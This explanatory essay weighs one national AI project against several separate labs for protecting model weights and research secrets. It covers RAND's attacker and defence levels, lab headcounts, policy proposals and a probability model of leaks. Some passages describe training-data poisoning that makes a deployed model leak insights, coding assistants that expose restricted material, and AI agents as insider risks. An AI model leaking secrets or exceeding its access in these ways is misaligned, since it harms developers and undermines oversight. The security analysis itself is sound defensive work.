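# Project size and the security of AI model weights and secrets: one national project or several labs?

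## What could be stolen, by whom, and who has access now

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has two kinds of secret that a rival firm or a foreign intelligence service would want. Its *model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Its *algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. In the United States, several private companies hold such secrets separately, each with its own defences. Some writers on AI policy want the federal government to gather the companies' most advanced work into one national project, while others oppose the idea, and both sides cite security. They disagree partly about the number of *access holders* (employees, contractors, suppliers or AI agents able to reach a given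 secret), because each one is another way for the secret to get out.

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, graded attackers and defences on two matching five-step scales. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026 by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extended the scheme from weights to insights.

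### Weights and insights

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fill a terabyte, and a thief with a 100-megabit connection would need about 22 hours to copy them. This size helps the defender, who can keep the file on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. The second of the five defence levels in the 2024 report already bars weights from laptops and other local devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rule removes whole categories of attack. Nevo and colleagues distinguished five settings in which weights need protection, from the training run to the model's deployment, but a company can still count the copies.

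Most staff who work with a model need only its outputs, which they can get through an interface without access to the weights. A company could therefore double its workforce without giving anyone else the ability to copy the weights. The 2024 report advises developers to reduce the number of people who can copy them.

Insights are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for things such as new model architectures, better ways of cleaning training data, methods that make a finished model run faster, and techniques applied after the main training. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training. The term excludes raw data, the weights themselves and public knowledge. A single insight often exists at once in code on researchers' machines, documentation, chat messages, slides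 for executives and people's memories.

The number of people with access to an insight depends on how many need it for their work. A small research team can keep some tricks to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers and IT staff apply them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that risk generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. As a company grows, the number of people who know its insights will therefore tend to grow too, but the number with access to its weights need not.

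Small insights are also easier to steal than large ones. Nobody can memorise a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, but a useful prompt format takes only a few sentences to explain. The RAND team found no strong correlation between a secret's size and its value. Its example of a small but valuable insight is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Experts the team consulted said that an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

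When an engineer resigns, the company can cut off their access to the weights the same day, but the engineer still remembers the company's insights. An insight could therefore leak through anyone who has ever learned it, and that group only grows until the insight becomes public or goes stale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

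Weights and insights also suit different thieves. Stolen weights give a thief a working model with no further research. A stolen insight doesn't come with a model to run, but a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply it to every later generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an adversary who had obtained the core of RLHF before its publication could have improved any large language model it trained from then on. A thief without those resources might still sell the idea to someone who has them.

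Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. On that trend, a laggard that stole a full year of a leader's algorithmic insights would gain about as much as it would by tripling its computing power.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND grades attackers by *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5, based on the size of the operation, not on who runs it. The figures below are rough upper limits, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from RAND's 2024 report.

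| Grade | Size of the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
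| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human spying and physical operations, one year, up to $10 million, with state backing | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

How often states can mount OC4 and OC5 operations matters to the choice between one project and several. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so such a state could target every American lab at once. There are only a handful of OC5 operations, so the states that run them have to choose their targets.

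OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher. The researcher has almost no budget and no hacking team, but already has the access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get. Nevo and colleagues group the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. An employee planted or recruited by a foreign state is harder to defend against than either, because that person combines an insider's access with a government's resources.

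Each defence level corresponds to the attacker grade of the same number. RAND calls the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and the levels for insights ISL1 to ISL5, and both scales have the same aims. ISL1 should stop amateurs and untargeted attacks. ISL2 should stop most professionals who look for easy openings and move on if they find none. ISL3 is the first level meant to hold against criminal syndicates and the company's own staff. RAND notes that one knowledgeable employee can be enough to steal an insight. ISL4 should stop most of the standard operations of leading intelligence services. It should also limit how much a planted employee can learn, mainly through compartments, which are parts of a project whose secrets are open only to listed people.

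RAND describes ISL5, which concerns OC5 operations, in weaker terms than ISL4. A system at ISL4 "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, while one at ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. Even the highest level does not assure protection against a determined major power.

The insight levels supplement the weight levels, partly because a model's weights can reveal some of the algorithmic work behind it. A company may still aim for different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that pursues WSL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. That developer would be protecting its weights against foreign intelligence agencies and its insights against opportunists.

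The RAND team held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to build the insight levels, with twenty experts in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security. The experts judged whether attackers of each grade could carry out each attack on a list, and how well defences could counter those attacks. The team turned these yes-or-no ratings into five-point scores and compared the two sets to see where the draft levels were too weak or too strong. The final catalogue lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to armed break-in.

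Most of the 44 come from the 2024 report, and six are new. Five of the new ones don't require stealing a file: drawing secrets out of people in conversation, getting them from former employees, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside them, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a deployed model leaks insights.

The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from and through people. They also rated several attacks as feasible for every grade of attacker, including OC1. These attacks exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and staff who can be tricked, and they depend more on the defender's lapses than on the attacker's skill. The ratings are 20 people's judgements about what attackers could do, and don't measure how often such attacks happen. The experts agreed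 on ISL1 and ISL2, but some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential.

### Access at the labs today

The number of lab employees who could leak secrets has grown very fast. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of the news outlet The Information, reported 2023 figures showing that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 within a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, it had roughly 5,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short item on a news-digest site. If that secondhand figure is about right, Anthropic grew roughly seventeenfold in under three years. Its staff is still small for its revenue. Mentat notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue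 passed $30 billion, and that Anthropic reached that revenue with less than a sixth as many.

Headcount is a rough guide to how many people and systems have access to a company's secrets. It includes salespeople and lawyers who never see a training recipe, and it leaves out contractors, suppliers with access to information, people who have resigned, and software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show an employee material that the employee has no permission to see. One such tool can make a careful access list ineffective, and a company that gives more of its research work to AI agents increases the number of systems with access without hiring anybody.

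The RAND team thinks that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which largely match ordinary good practice. It expects that developers could begin on ISL3 now, but that ISL4 and ISL5 would take years of preparation and perhaps government help. This hedged estimate covers the industry as a whole and rests on expert opinion and published literature, not on inspections of particular companies. If it is right, the labs' insights are exposed to the standard operations of a major intelligence service.

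### The present arrangement and the alternative

The companies at the frontier in the United States are private, and the federal government's main statement of what it expects of them is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

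The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor is to check them again, and an independent board committee is to oversee all of this work. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards.

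The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves room for later laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

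As Mascellino describes them, all four layers deal with what models might do, and none covers protecting weights and research secrets from theft. Each company therefore still decides for itself how many people can access its secrets and how closely to monitor those people. The third layer could slightly increase the number of people with access if outside auditors need to see sensitive systems.

The alternative is a *consolidated national project*, a single government-led effort that absorbs the frontier work of the separate labs. One organisation would hold the weights and insights that several companies now hold separately, and its leaders would decide which of these each of the companies' former employees could see. Without joining such a project, a private lab could ask the state to vet its staff or accredit its buildings, as RAND suggests the highest security levels may require, and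 keep its own weights and researchers.

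## The arguments for one national project and for several labs

### How the proposal developed

Years before anyone in Washington proposed a national project, some observers had compared AI research with the nuclear physics of the 1930s. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) applied the comparison to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every kind of mental work. By 1942 physicists understood the theory of an atomic bomb well enough that the rest was largely engineering, which money could speed up. If AGI research reached the same stage, one well-funded actor could build AGI much sooner than its rivals expected. According to the paper, the field in 2020 was much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

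That argument was about speed. Security became prominent in the debate in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), OpenAI had fired him that year, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. In one of the essays, *The Project*, he predicted that the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort that would be under way some time between late 2026 and 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could be done without outright nationalisation, through a joint venture between AI labs, cloud-computing companies and the government that resembled the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed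 Martin.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a version of this idea, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). That wording is about reaching AGI first, not preventing theft. Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a legal route the government might take. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services and make companies accept defence contracts. If the government used it to claim most of the country's AI computing power, no private company could train a frontier model, and the government would have a single project without nationalising any company. Whether this would work is disputed, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

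Other advisers wanted several projects. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, argued in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* that AGI was not purely a hardware contest and that the country could therefore pursue more than one "moonshot" at a time. SCSP also wanted the government to have its own large AI system on a military base, with a general in charge. The government's project would be in addition to the private ones.

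In April 2025 Matt Chessen, a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, responded directly to the Commission. Their paper, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), proposed the Apollo space programme as a better model because it was public and civilian. They thought that knowledge of modern AI had spread irreversibly since 2017, and that "trying to lock up AGI knowledge will likely fail". They still wanted the government and industry to protect expensive models against theft. Their point about knowledge applies best to techniques that the labs have already published. Aschenbrenner thought that the leading labs had stopped publishing, so their newer insights were still worth guarding.

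### The case for one project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, expect that merging the labs would strengthen security, other things being equal. A single project might have fewer security systems that could fail and fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one lab, and its closeness to the government would give it access to the best protection the state has. Hadshar and Davidson still lean against a merger because of the power it would concentrate.

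Separate labs also let a thief target the least secure one. One reader who replied to Hadshar and Davidson online doubted that several projects could come anywhere near the security of one, because the group is only as secure as its weakest member. How much this matters depends on how close the labs are in capability. A poorly defended lab's weights have limited value to a state that wants to catch up if the lab is a year behind the leader, but if the labs are level, the thief loses almost nothing by stealing from it. The same reader pointed out that more projects at a given level of capability means more people who can leak. If three labs separately discover the same technique, three teams know the secret, while a merged project might need only one team to know it.

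The argument that has drawn the most attention is that private companies cannot stop a determined state. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner accepts that companies could probably handle ordinary commercial spying with good existing practice, but he thinks a full Chinese effort, with billions of dollars and thousands of staff, would be different. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash programme by private industry, China could probably still take the weights if that were its top priority. Getting the probability down to single digits would require, "more or less, a government project". This is one person's estimate, and Aschenbrenner does not show how the expert arrived at it.

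He lists security measures that he thinks only the state can supply. The state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, defend data centres physically, and draw on the National Security Agency (NSA), which has long experience of state hacking. In his sketch, data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and all researchers would work in sealed facilities of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive classified material. No one could run code without sign-off from several people.

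RAND's 2024 study supports part of this, since it found, as Hastings-Woodhouse reports, that without government help private companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. But the government could help several companies without merging them. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner goes further, writing that security alone is "in some sense" enough to make a government project necessary, because the restrictions on researchers would be very invasive and only the government could provide the infrastructure. These are reasons for heavy state involvement, but they do not show that the labs must become one organisation.

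Competition between labs gives a better reason for common control. If a security measure slows research by 10 percent, a lab that adopts it falls behind its rivals, so each lab has a motive to skip it. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would be better off if every lab accepted the delay. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, guessed that the company's leaders know China has probably got in, but that they expect little punishment for bad security and would lose the race if they slowed down to fix it. A single project would have no domestic rival to fall behind, but a rule that bound every lab equally would remove much of the same pressure.

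Harris and Harris make the most detailed case for state counterintelligence. They work at Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They concluded that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and that the US government should assume China already knows every lab's algorithmic secrets. One former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws in the company's systems. One could have let users access the weights, and the other could have let any employee copy them out undetected. The researcher said staff reported both flaws, but the company left them unfixed for months.

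Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out long passages of their report, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. "Almost certainly" is the judgement of experienced people who know how such spying works, not a count of known spies.

In addition to stricter guarding, Harris and Harris propose that investigators check where employees' relatives live and where employees have travelled, and continue monitoring their communications after hiring. A counterintelligence team would look for spies inside and outside the project and act against them, including through operations abroad. A private company can hire investigators, but it cannot run operations against a foreign intelligence service. They also report that several teams have studied rebuilding an existing data centre to the necessary standard and tentatively concluded that it could not be done. If the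 teams are right, several labs would need several new sites, which makes sharing one more attractive.

Private labs also face a security risk because their customers use the models online. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there is no reliable way yet to connect an AI system to the internet and know that attackers can't use the connection to extract its weights. A government project could keep its best models offline, but the rest of the country would get much less use out of them.

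### The case for several labs

Hadshar and Davidson, who do not defend the labs' present security, argue that the government could improve it without merging the labs, and that a merger might undo some of its own benefits. The number of security systems to protect grows with the number of projects, but the number of people and buildings grows with the total size of the projects. A single project could therefore give spies more openings than the labs it replaced if it were sufficiently larger than all of them combined.

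Whether a national project would involve fewer people than several labs depends on the kind of project. Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers would be a much smaller group than the staff of a single large lab today. But he also expects the project to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which many other people would have to build, run, supply and guard. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and Soviet spies got into it. Most of those workers knew few of its secrets, just as most construction workers on an AI site would never see a training recipe. But the construction workers would still give an intelligence service more people to approach and more ways to tamper with equipment.

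A merged project would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think it might provoke more serious attacks than any lab faces now, and sooner, leaving its defenders less time to prepare. Even if its defences were better than those of any lab today, they might fail more often against these attacks.

A successful theft from a merged project would also do more damage. A spy inside one lab today can reach that lab's weights and insights, but not its competitors' secrets. After a merger, a well-placed spy might reach the best ideas of every former lab, unless the project kept them apart. This objection is weaker if the labs have mostly found the same techniques independently, because a merger would then put little extra at risk, and the merged project could protect each technique in one place.

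Hadshar and Davidson think the most important question is whether the government could secure several labs. "We don't see why the USG [US government] can't secure multiple projects in principle," they write, adding that they are not experts in security. The government could protect the labs itself, since it has the same interest in keeping weights from China whoever owns them. Or it could set very high standards and leave the companies to meet them, which they would have enormous commercial reasons to do. Aschenbrenner's own comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin gives this some support, since they are separate companies that both hold military secrets under government supervision.

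Staffing is a harder problem for a closed national project. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of that lab's researchers were born abroad, and that a fairly high portion of its employees were Chinese nationals. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. If the project had absorbed all the American frontier labs, some of those who refused to join or failed the vetting would look for work overseas and take whatever insights they had with them. Harris and Harris accept that a project would face hard choices about such people, and suggest finding ways to clear talented foreigners instead of excluding them.

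Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject the national project outright. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They picture the Commission's proposal as a compound in the American desert, full of requisitioned chips and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and a rival could attack it. China, they argue, would not wait to see whether the United States gained a permanent advantage or lost control of the AI it had built.

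*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any state that tries to monopolise advanced AI should expect other states to sabotage the attempt. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies would first learn what to target. Recruited or blackmailed insiders could then tamper with training data, hackers could quietly degrade a training run, and as a last resort a state might fire missiles at data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

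Hendrycks and colleagues think that security against theft by a superpower is implausible for anyone. It could take years of extreme effort, drive foreign researchers out of American companies and force those who remained to move somewhere isolated. They would aim to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who leak out of conviction. That is roughly protection against OC3, the middle of RAND's five grades of attacker, whereas Aschenbrenner wants protection against OC5. Companies would limit access to weights to those who need it and run programmes against insider threats. The government would change the law so that companies could vet staff more thoroughly, and would share what it knows about foreign hacking methods and about dismissed employees who pose high risks.

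This helps the case for several labs less than it may seem. Hendrycks and colleagues think that neither one national project nor separate companies could keep secrets from China, and that leaks to a rival superpower matter less than a public release that would put dangerous models in terrorists' hands. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), their strategy also needs security that is strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage each other's projects. Someone who thinks that the United States must keep its lead over China will not accept those conditions.

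### Why Forethought leaves the question open

Hadshar and Davidson say it is "not clear" whether one project would reduce the chance that someone steals the weights. They argue that one project would make theft harder but also strengthen the motive for it, and they do not know how these effects balance. They present the paper as a rough research note and leave open the factual questions of how big a single project would be, how good security at several projects could become, and whether a merger would really provoke worse attacks.

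They do think a merger is more likely to stop weights from spreading to many hands than to stop China from getting them. The extra difficulty would probably stop most thieves, such as criminal groups and weaker states, because they could not greatly increase their effort. China has more resources and a stronger motive, since it is in a race with the United States. Policymakers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same argument, depending on whether they mainly fear terrorists or China.

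Another reply to the paper is that Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several at the same date, although most of the risks depend on how capable the AI is. A merged project with pooled computing power would probably be further ahead on any given day, which alone would make it a more tempting target. Several slower labs would face similar attackers later, when their models were as good. On this view, some of the "heavier attacks" come from faster progress rather than the merger itself, and the merger's real harm to security is that it leaves less time to prepare.

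### What has changed by late 2026

The federal government has become much more involved without merging any labs. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of a model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers and who may see its terms.

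These measures concern the release of models, not theft, but they bear on Hadshar and Davidson's claim that the state could impose security on several companies. The government has shown that it can make a leading lab act against its own commercial interest within days. This does not show that officials could judge and enforce technical security at half a dozen labs, and secrecy makes that harder to assess. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while members of Congress attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy.

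The administration's other initiatives also stop short of a merger. In July federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes the mission as an effort to speed up science with AI across 278 projects, which is a different aim from building a frontier model in one place. After the September accord with six companies, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief is a natural choice to organise counterintelligence help for the labs, but the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super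 Intelligence Force*), so it would need other powers to compel the labs.

Harris and Harris had changed their view earlier. A lab researcher had privately urged them to use their March 2024 report to recommend nationalising frontier research, which they thought extreme at the time. A year later they were planning how a national project might work, though they still did not want the government to run it day to day. They also urged Washington to secure the existing labs whether or not it started a national project.

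Support for public ownership has also come from the left, for reasons that have little to do with security. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation at the end of October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), because he does not want oligarchs to control a technology that he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. When readers took this as a plan to bail the companies out, he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). His argument would hold even if the labs had perfect security, and a project created for his reasons might not make counterintelligence its priority.

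Writers on national security have recently leaned towards protecting the companies as they are. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their view is close to Aschenbrenner's diagnosis, but without the merger he forecasts. His forecast has until 2028 to come true, but in early December 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies.

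### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute depends on the *per-person leak rate*, the chance that one access holder gives a secret away in a year. Harris and Harris expect vetting and monitoring to make a large difference, because they think that China systematically puts pressure on researchers through relatives and property there. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better vetting, but expect the loss of talent from the strictest kind to outweigh the gain in security. Aschenbrenner mentions an example that counts against his own side. Employees of quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these private firms keep their secrets. Clearances alone have not been enough to prevent leaks either. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, told AI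 Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began to require two people's approval for sensitive actions. None of these writers estimates the leak rate, with or without a clearance.

They also differ on how much compartments can achieve. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at a given lab need the details of a given breakthrough. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules for weights would apply only to small groups. If they are right, a project could employ tens of thousands of people and still show each secret to very few, which would greatly weaken the objection about size. But separate companies are already a kind of compartment, since an engineer at Google cannot see OpenAI's code. A merger would remove those barriers, and its managers would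 have to build new ones inside the project without losing the exchange of ideas that had made merging attractive.

The US government's record is a problem for both camps. Aschenbrenner concedes that it is imperfect, and his list of successful state hacking operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the government. People who described the ordinary Top Secret clearance process to Harris and Harris called it too slow and said it ignores useful public information. Most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well. Rejecting a government-led project for these reasons would still leave open who would protect several labs from the same foreign intelligence services, because Hadshar and Davidson also rely on the government for that.

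Hadshar and Davidson fear that merging the labs into one project would make attackers try harder. But Harris and Harris think sabotage is equally likely if private companies carry on alone, and some of the security specialists they interviewed expect China to steal the weights of any American lab that gets close to superintelligence. RAND counts only a handful of OC5 operations, and a merger would let all of them concentrate on one target. A merger would matter less for OC4 teams, which are numerous enough to attack every lab anyway. Merging can provoke more effort only if intelligence agencies are still holding some back. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was holding back because its leaders did not yet fully believe in AGI, and he expected that to change within a few years.

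## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people

### The basic model

Both sides of the dispute over a national project assume that risk rises with the number of access holders, but neither says how steeply. Elementary probability gives a first answer. Let p be the per-person leak rate, N the number of access holders and t the number of years. Each access holder keeps the secret through one year with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that all N of them keep it for t years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × t times. When p is small, that product is almost exactly e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

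1 − e^(−pNt)

The expected number of leaks over the period is pNt. Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000, a round number for illustration, and that the secret must be kept for three years. With 1,000 access holders, the expected number of leaks is 0.3 and the chance of at least one is 26 percent. The chance is 78 percent with 5,000 people and 95 percent with 10,000. To keep the chance under 10 percent, a project could give access to only about 350 people.

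Doubling the headcount squares the chance of keeping the secret. A thousand people have a 74 percent chance of keeping it for three years, and 2,000 people have a 55 percent chance. The risk of a leak rises almost in proportion to the number of people at first, then flattens as it nears 100 percent. Going from nobody to 1,000 people adds 26 percentage points, but going from 9,000 to 10,000 adds less than two. A company that weighs each new person's usefulness against the added risk therefore has a strong reason to restrict access when few people have it, but very little reason once many do. This reasoning assumes that a second leak does no further harm. If each leak goes to a different rival, the expected number of leaks is the better measure, and it rises in proportion to the number of people.

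In the formula, 1,000 people who hold a secret for ten years pose the same risk as 10,000 who hold it for one, because both amount to 10,000 person-years. A project that grows steadily from 1,000 to 5,000 people over three years accumulates 9,000 person-years, so at the same p its chance of a leak is 59 percent.

### Who counts towards N

N is the number of people who can reach a particular secret, so it differs between secrets within the same company. A lab with 5,000 employees might have 50 people who can copy its weights and 1,000 who understand a training technique. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers count access this way, telling regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can use an internal model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further for a purpose), and how many can reach its weights.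 The last group would include people with access to retired models that are still highly capable.

Laws in California and New York already require developers to report on the risks of using models internally, but let the companies decide most of what the reports contain. Outsiders therefore have only guesses about how many people have access, such as Aschenbrenner's figure of thousands across the labs. Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive the access counts in confidence, because details of insider defences could help a malicious employee.

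N includes contractors who can reach the secret. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list six well-known insiders who abused access to government information or systems, and two of them, Snowden and Harold Martin, worked for contractors. N also includes administrators who can grant themselves access, even if they have never opened the file. Suppliers' staff count too if they can reach the secret, though the lab may not know who they are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vendors with access to information among the routes for an attack, along with front companies that pose as ordinary business partners.

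Former employees still count toward N for any insight they learned. Suppose a lab has 1,000 people who know a technique, and each year 200 of them leave and 200 newcomers learn it. After three years, employees have accumulated 3,000 person-years of knowing the technique, and former employees another 900. If former employees leak at the same rate as current ones, counting them raises the chance of a leak over the three years from 26 to 32 percent.

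AI agents are harder to count than people. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model with authorised access to sensitive material is an insider in the same sense as a person, since official definitions of insider risk cover accidental as well as deliberate harm. An agent might disclose a secret by mistake. Most US government rules on insiders, however, refer to persons or personnel, and so may not cover agents. Adding each running copy of a model to N would overstate the number of independent risks, because copies share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Extra copies may add little risk if the model is reliable, but an unreliable model could make the same error in many places at once.

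### Estimating the leak rate from exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes asked how long a large group could hide something such as a faked moon landing. He assumed that members mostly try to keep the secret, that leaks are rare and independent, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose it.

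He then worked backwards from three real secrets that came out. For each, he took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then.

| Secret | People | Years to exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
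| The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes meant these numbers to favour the conspirators. For the PRISM case he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though he knew that far fewer had probably heard of the programme, because a larger headcount gives a lower estimate of each person's chance of leaking. Using the lowest rate, he calculated that at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure. He concluded that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

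His highest estimate is about 60 times his lowest, which makes a large difference for an AI project. The next table applies the basic model over three years to both estimates and to the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million).

| Access holders | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 100 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.4% | 10% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 26% | 52% |
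| 5,000 | 6% | 78% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 95% | 99.9% |

A project with 5,000 access holders would probably keep its secret at the lowest leak rate and almost certainly lose it at the highest. Someone who knows only a project's headcount can tell that adding people raises the risk, but not whether the risk is tolerable.

### Errors in the formula

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that it mishandled groups that shrink. One of the paper's graphs showed the chance that a secret had leaked rising to 38 percent after 29 years, then falling as the conspirators died. A cumulative chance cannot fall, because a secret that is out stays out.

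Grimes had put the number of conspirators at the end of the period into a formula that holds only when the number is constant. His *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time, much as the basic model does by counting person-years. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

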